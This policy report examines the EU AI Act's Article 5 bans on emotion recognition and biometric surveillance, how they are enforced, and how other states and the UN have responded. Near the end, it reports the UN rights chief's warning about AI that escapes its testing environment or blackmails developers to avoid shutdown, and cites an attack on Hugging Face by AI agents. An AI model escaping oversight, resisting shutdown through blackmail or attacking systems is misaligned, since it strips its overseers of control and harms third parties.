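The scientific case against emotion recognition rests largely on a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which the Commission cites in its guidelines. They examined more than 1,000 studies to see whether faces reliably reveal emotions. People scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also varied between cultures and situations. Recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, lists the same problems: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

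Later research has not overturned this. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies in 2021 and found that people who felt a basic emotion often didn't make the face that the standard theory predicts. Alan Cowen and colleagues found more regularity that year. They used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. But they studied contexts such as weddings and sports rather than what people felt. A pattern across millions of videos is also weak evidence of whether one frowning pupil is frustrated.

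*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* objects that if emotion recognition is so unreliable, it is odd to ban it only at work and in education, because inaccurate systems can do harm elsewhere too. Recital 44 also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and pupils, but the study notes that the imbalance is even greater in migration and policing.

The best reply is that the two problems matter most when they occur together. A shopper who dislikes the cameras can go to another shop, while an employee cannot easily refuse to be monitored. This explains why the European Commission would let a call centre track its customers' anger but not its workers'. But asylum seekers cannot easily refuse either, and the ban does not stop border guards from tracking their emotions.

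Suppose a call centre's software measures only customers' anger, but the manager gives lower bonuses to staff whose customers end their calls angry. This may be legal, because the system doesn't infer workers' emotions. Yet the workers lose money because of an unreliable guess about a customer's feelings. The guidelines do not discuss this arrangement.

The restriction to biometric data also produces odd results. Article 5 bars an employer from inferring a worker's mood from her typing rhythm, but not from using software to detect anger in the wording of her emails. A system may detect a driver's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state, but may not look for burnout or depression in staff. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly because it could otherwise allow general monitoring.

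The ban on emotion recognition is easier to apply than the one on manipulation, because a regulator does not need to prove harm. It is a good candidate for copying, preferably extended to cover police and border guards. Legislators should justify it more on grounds of power and privacy than of inaccuracy, because software that read emotions perfectly would arguably be even worse for an employee who wanted to keep her feelings to herself.

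### Cameras in France and Hungary

France authorised AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics in a May 2023 law. Police and transport operators could test software that scanned CCTV and drone footage for eight kinds of events, such as abandoned bags, fires and crowd surges. The law covered major sporting, cultural and recreational events at particular risk, and it did not allow facial recognition.

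An official evaluation found that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas and poor at spotting abandoned objects. The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it to 2027 as part of a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then proposed another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the Senate passed that bill in June 2025.

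Article 5 does not cover this kind of surveillance, because the software looks for events and does not identify anyone. The ban on predicting crime does not cover it either. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission accepts systems that flag suspicious behaviour in a crowd if a human meaningfully assesses the result. La Quadrature du Net objects that software which analyses how bodies move already processes biometric data. Even if that is right, the ban on live identification applies only to systems that identify people. The Commission therefore has little basis under Article 5 for acting against the French trial.

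Hungary went much further in March 2025, when its parliament banned assemblies that violate the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. In practice, this banned Pride marches. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

Whether this violated Article 5 depends mostly on timing. If police matched faces during the march or shortly afterwards, the ban would apply, because attending a forbidden march fits none of the exceptions. If they compared photos with a database a week later, Article 5 would not apply. The system would be classed as high-risk, and the main duties for high-risk systems are still postponed. Protesters who fear a fine will probably stay at home whether the matching is immediate or delayed.

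Recital 32 supports treating live identification more strictly than searches of recorded footage because its impact is immediate and there are limited opportunities to check or correct a match. Police may also need to search old footage to find a murderer. But those reasons do not justify searching for peaceful protesters. According to *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, Parliament had proposed banning identification from recorded footage unless a judge authorised it and police strictly needed it for a specific serious crime. That rule would have protected the marchers, and a country that copies Article 5 should consider adding it.

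The European Commission said it was examining the Hungarian law, and von der Leyen called on the authorities to let the march go ahead. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest on 28 June 2025, and the police announced in July that they would not pursue participants. National authorities could not yet enforce Article 5, and even if they had been able to, a Hungarian authority would have had to act against the Hungarian police. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, but that usually takes years, and a country outside the EU would not have even that safeguard.

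### Enforcement so far

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted a lack of announced cases under Article 5. This may be because companies dropped the banned practices or because many countries were late in naming regulators. It is too early to tell which explanation matters more.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, according to the European Commission. Paul, Weiss says affected people can also ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gives them no express right to damages.

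So far, authorities and courts have mostly used other laws against similar practices. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million under the GDPR in September 2024. The company argued that its database of faces helped fight crime, but the authority did not accept this as a legitimate interest, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, also under the GDPR. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, on human rights grounds.

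The Dutch justice ministry also told the country's probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, and an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and breached privacy law. If OxRec also relied on a person's criminal record, Article 5 would probably not have banned it, because of the word "solely" in the ban on predicting crime. Other countries may therefore get more protection from copying Europe's data protection law than from copying Article 5, at least until a court or regulator has applied the bans.

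## Have other countries and international bodies adopted the bans?

Several governments have banned some of the practices in Article 5, but no country outside the EU's single market has adopted the whole list. CEPA notes that Norway is writing the entire AI Act into its own law, but Norway belongs to the single market and generally has to adopt its rules. Other governments have chosen the bans that suit them, often with wider exceptions. International texts mostly leave each state to decide what to ban.

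### Why bans rarely spread through markets

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by taking their business elsewhere, which Bradford calls inelasticity. The product must also be non-divisible. Crum explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) that a product is non-divisible when a separate EU version would be so hard or expensive to make that companies prefer to follow EU rules everywhere. The GDPR met these conditions quite well, and firms such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

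Suppose a vendor sells call-centre software that infers workers' stress from their voices. It can't avoid the EU's strict ban by moving its headquarters, and leaving the EU would mean giving up a market of 450 million people. But it can switch the feature off for workers in the EU and leave it on in Dallas or Manila. That costs very little, while dropping the feature worldwide would end all income from it.

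A vendor that has to improve its training data, by contrast, pays for the better data once and can then use it in every country. Bans therefore fail Bradford's last condition more often than the Act's other rules do.

In January 2026, after the outrage over Grok's fake nudes, the social network X stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. This restriction applied to all users, but X blocked the generation of such pictures only in places where they were illegal. Companies can also drop a practice everywhere for their own reasons. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its facial analysis service in 2022, when the AI Act was only a proposal, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are.

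Scholars disagreed about the Act's global influence well before it was final. Crum describes Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, writing in 2022, as particularly confident. They listed many ways the Act could change the behaviour of companies and legislatures abroad. Their case is most convincing for products that are expensive to build in two versions.

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler looked at the main provisions separately and predicted that the bans would "mostly be restricted to the EU". He argued that LinkedIn would struggle to follow EU rules only in Europe because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, while a developer that adapts hiring software to each client and region could do so easily. Emotion recognition for offices and schools is usually more like the hiring software, so Engler's prediction seems right for that ban.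 It is less certain for manipulation by a chatbot, since a company may train one model for all its users.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry more about the effects of the Act spreading. As Crum summarises their view, the Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which protect fundamental rights poorly, so countries that copied it would copy that weakness. This criticism applies more to the Act's duties for high-risk systems than to its bans, which don't depend on safety tests, though a country that copies a ban may well copy its exceptions too.

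Crum expects regulators to watch one another and borrow selectively, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. It was too early to test this prediction when he published it in August 2025. The national laws that have taken effect since fit it better than they fit the idea that the EU sets the world's rules.

Market pressure has even less effect on foreign police. A police force in São Paulo sells nothing in the EU, so the EU cannot threaten to shut it out of the market. Its supplier can follow Article 5 in Europe and ignore it in Brazil, and because of the export gap, the supplier may even be European. Engler expected the rules on government use to "serve as inspiration for the rest of the world" at most. Limits on foreign police have to come from their own legislatures.

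### What other legislatures have banned

The table compares five laws with the version of Brazil's bill that its Senate passed.

| Law or bill | Status | Bans that resemble Article 5 | Main gaps and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies | Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; social scoring by public authorities; predicting crime from personal traits or past behaviour; live biometric identification in public; child sexual abuse material | Emotion recognition is legal as a high-risk use; police have broad exceptions for live identification |
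| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | None | The law sets duties for "high-impact" systems instead |
| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since January 2026 | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; social scoring; sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data; inferring emotions without consent | Other Kazakh laws can authorise some of these practices |
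| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | Seriously harmful deception with faked people or events; exploiting vulnerable groups | No ban on social scoring or live facial recognition |
| Peru, 2025 regulation under Law 31814 | In force since January 2026 | Manipulation; sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data; predicting crime from profiles | Mass surveillance is legal if it has a legal basis and is proportionate |
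| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Social scoring by government; some biometric identification by government; AI made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Most bans require intent; no ban on emotion recognition |

The closest match to a single EU ban is a Texas law that forbids social scoring by government bodies. Lawmakers very probably took this ban from the EU, since its conditions are nearly the same as those in Article 5 and appear in the same order. An early draft of the law also had EU-style duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers dropped those duties and kept a short list of bans.

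The other Texan bans are much narrower than they look. The manipulation ban covers only systems that someone intentionally develops or deploys to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so a companion chatbot that guilt-trips a lonely user into staying online would be legal. The biometric identification ban applies only if gathering the data would infringe a right that people already have under other law, so it adds little. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Still, a conservative state whose leaders dislike European regulation has banned social scoring by government in wording close to the EU's.

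Brazil's bill has the most detailed list of bans and goes beyond Article 5 in places. It would ban autonomous weapons, and the Senate voted to ban AI that helps produce child sexual abuse material almost two years before the EU's ban took effect. But the bill is much weaker on live facial recognition, which police could use to find anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant and to catch people committing crimes that carry more than two years in prison. The EU requires a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

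São Paulo already runs a large camera network, Smart Sampa, that searches crowds for fugitives, and the bill would presumably let it continue. A ban that allows the country's best-known example of the practice is hard to describe as a red line, even if catching fugitives is a good aim.

Among the laws already in force, Kazakhstan's covers the most of Article 5. But the EU bans emotion recognition at work, while Kazakhstan allows it with the person's consent. An employee who fears losing her job will usually consent, so the consent exception removes most of the protection. Other laws can also authorise some of the banned practices, so the government can make exceptions later without amending the list of bans. In a country with weak courts and little political opposition, this power matters more than how closely the wording follows the EU's.

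The 2025 drafts of Vietnam's AI law included an unacceptable-risk category closer to the EU's, but the final law dropped it. The final list of prohibited acts also includes making or spreading fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. This ban gives the state more power over what people publish, whereas the limits on facial recognition in Article 5 of the EU Act are meant to restrain the state.

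Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, according to CEPA, but analysts doubt that its authorities have the means to enforce them. South Korea's law bans no AI practices, although it borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency and the country is often described as having followed Europe. The law's highest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000.

CEPA says few countries have copied the Act because it is complex and its checks on companies are expensive. Both are good reasons to avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but they explain much less about the bans, because a parliament can forbid social scoring in a paragraph without needing auditors. Governments that leave out the limits on surveillance probably want to keep the option of using it.

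### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it contains no list of bans. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore carry out the assessment, decide that no ban is necessary and still comply.

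An earlier proposal for the treaty was more specific. In December 2021, an expert committee suggested that states particularly consider bans on social scoring for access to essential services and on biometric systems that could lead to mass surveillance. But the negotiators included observer states such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which had no lists of banned practices at home. If the treaty had banned specific practices, some of these states would probably have refused to sign.

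The EU had its own reasons not to push for a list of bans in the treaty. The European Commission negotiated for the EU under instructions to keep the treaty compatible with the AI Act. EU lawmakers had agreed on the Act's own bans, in Article 5, only in December 2023, a few months before the treaty text was final, and a different set in the treaty could have forced them to reopen that agreement. Under the treaty's Article 16 as it stands, the EU can cite Article 5 as its assessment of which uses to ban.

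The US and some other countries also wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities unless a state chose to include companies, while the EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise, a party must apply the treaty's obligations to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other companies, it may either apply the same obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

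Ten parties, including the EU, Britain, Israel and the US, signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025 it did not have enough. The Biden administration signed for the US, but ratification under President Trump seems very unlikely because he rejects international control over AI.

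This treaty would be the easiest international text to turn into a global baseline, since it is binding and open to states outside Europe. But its parties would first have to agree on a list of banned practices, perhaps in a later protocol, and they avoided doing so in the original negotiations.

### The United Nations

The clearest international statement against specific uses of AI comes from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 member states at the time adopted it, including China and Russia. The US was not then a member.

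This sentence is broader than Article 5 and has no exceptions for police. But the Recommendation is not binding and defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can easily argue that its own cameras are not mass surveillance. States have to report on how they carry out the Recommendation, but UNESCO cannot punish them for ignoring it. The sentence shows that nearly every government will reject these practices in principle, at least while the terms stay vague.

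The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, Resolution 78/265, in March 2024. The US drafted it and more than 120 other states co-sponsored it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution does not name specific practices to ban. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that poses undue risks to human rights, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s AI resolution*.

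Read strictly, that clause could cover most of the practices Article 5 bans. But each government judges its own systems, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Hungary could say that using facial recognition at a Pride march poses no "undue" risk, and no UN body could overrule it.

UN experts and officials, who cannot make law, have been more specific than the member states. Independent experts on business and human rights asked governments to set clear red lines on systems such as real-time facial recognition, according to a statement on ReliefWeb. The UN human rights office recommends that states ban AI systems whose serious risks they cannot effectively reduce, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

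#### The Global Dialogue and the Human Rights Council

Nearly 170 states took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The most common theme was access to AI technology, which many poorer countries consider more urgent than bans.

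Some developing countries support human rights rules for AI. Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77. Three months later, Bangladesh, another member, led the Human Rights Council's first resolution specifically on AI, which the Council adopted by consensus on 6 October. The other sponsors in its core group were Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). Joint statements by the Group of 77's more than 130 governments tend to leave out whatever some of them dislike.

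The resolution insists that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity, according to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026). Civil society groups welcomed its attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted in a joint statement, ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), that it does not deal sufficiently with "the harms by AI-enabled surveillance" or with freedom of assembly. Article 5 limits the police on these subjects, and governments find them the hardest to agree on. Like the General Assembly's text, the resolution does not bind states.

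#### Türk's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had opened that session of the Council a month earlier by calling for "agreed red lines". He addressed the call to countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains. But the red lines in his speech, *HRC63* (2026), concerned advanced AI that could threaten humanity's existence. AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful", he said. His spokeswoman mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and cited July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

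The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the EU's bans concern what people do with AI, while Türk wants limits on what AI can do. He also warned in his speech that digital surveillance had become a tool of repression in countries such as Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, but he did not ask for a red line against it. The country he praised for its AI governance was South Korea, whose law has no bans. If the UN's top human rights official does not hold up Article 5 as a model, governments are unlikely to feel much pressure from the UN to copy it.

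Vaguer texts do not always win consensus either. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI discussions by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The US and the EU had both objected to the draft, which concerned where countries should discuss civilian AI, not which uses they should ban.
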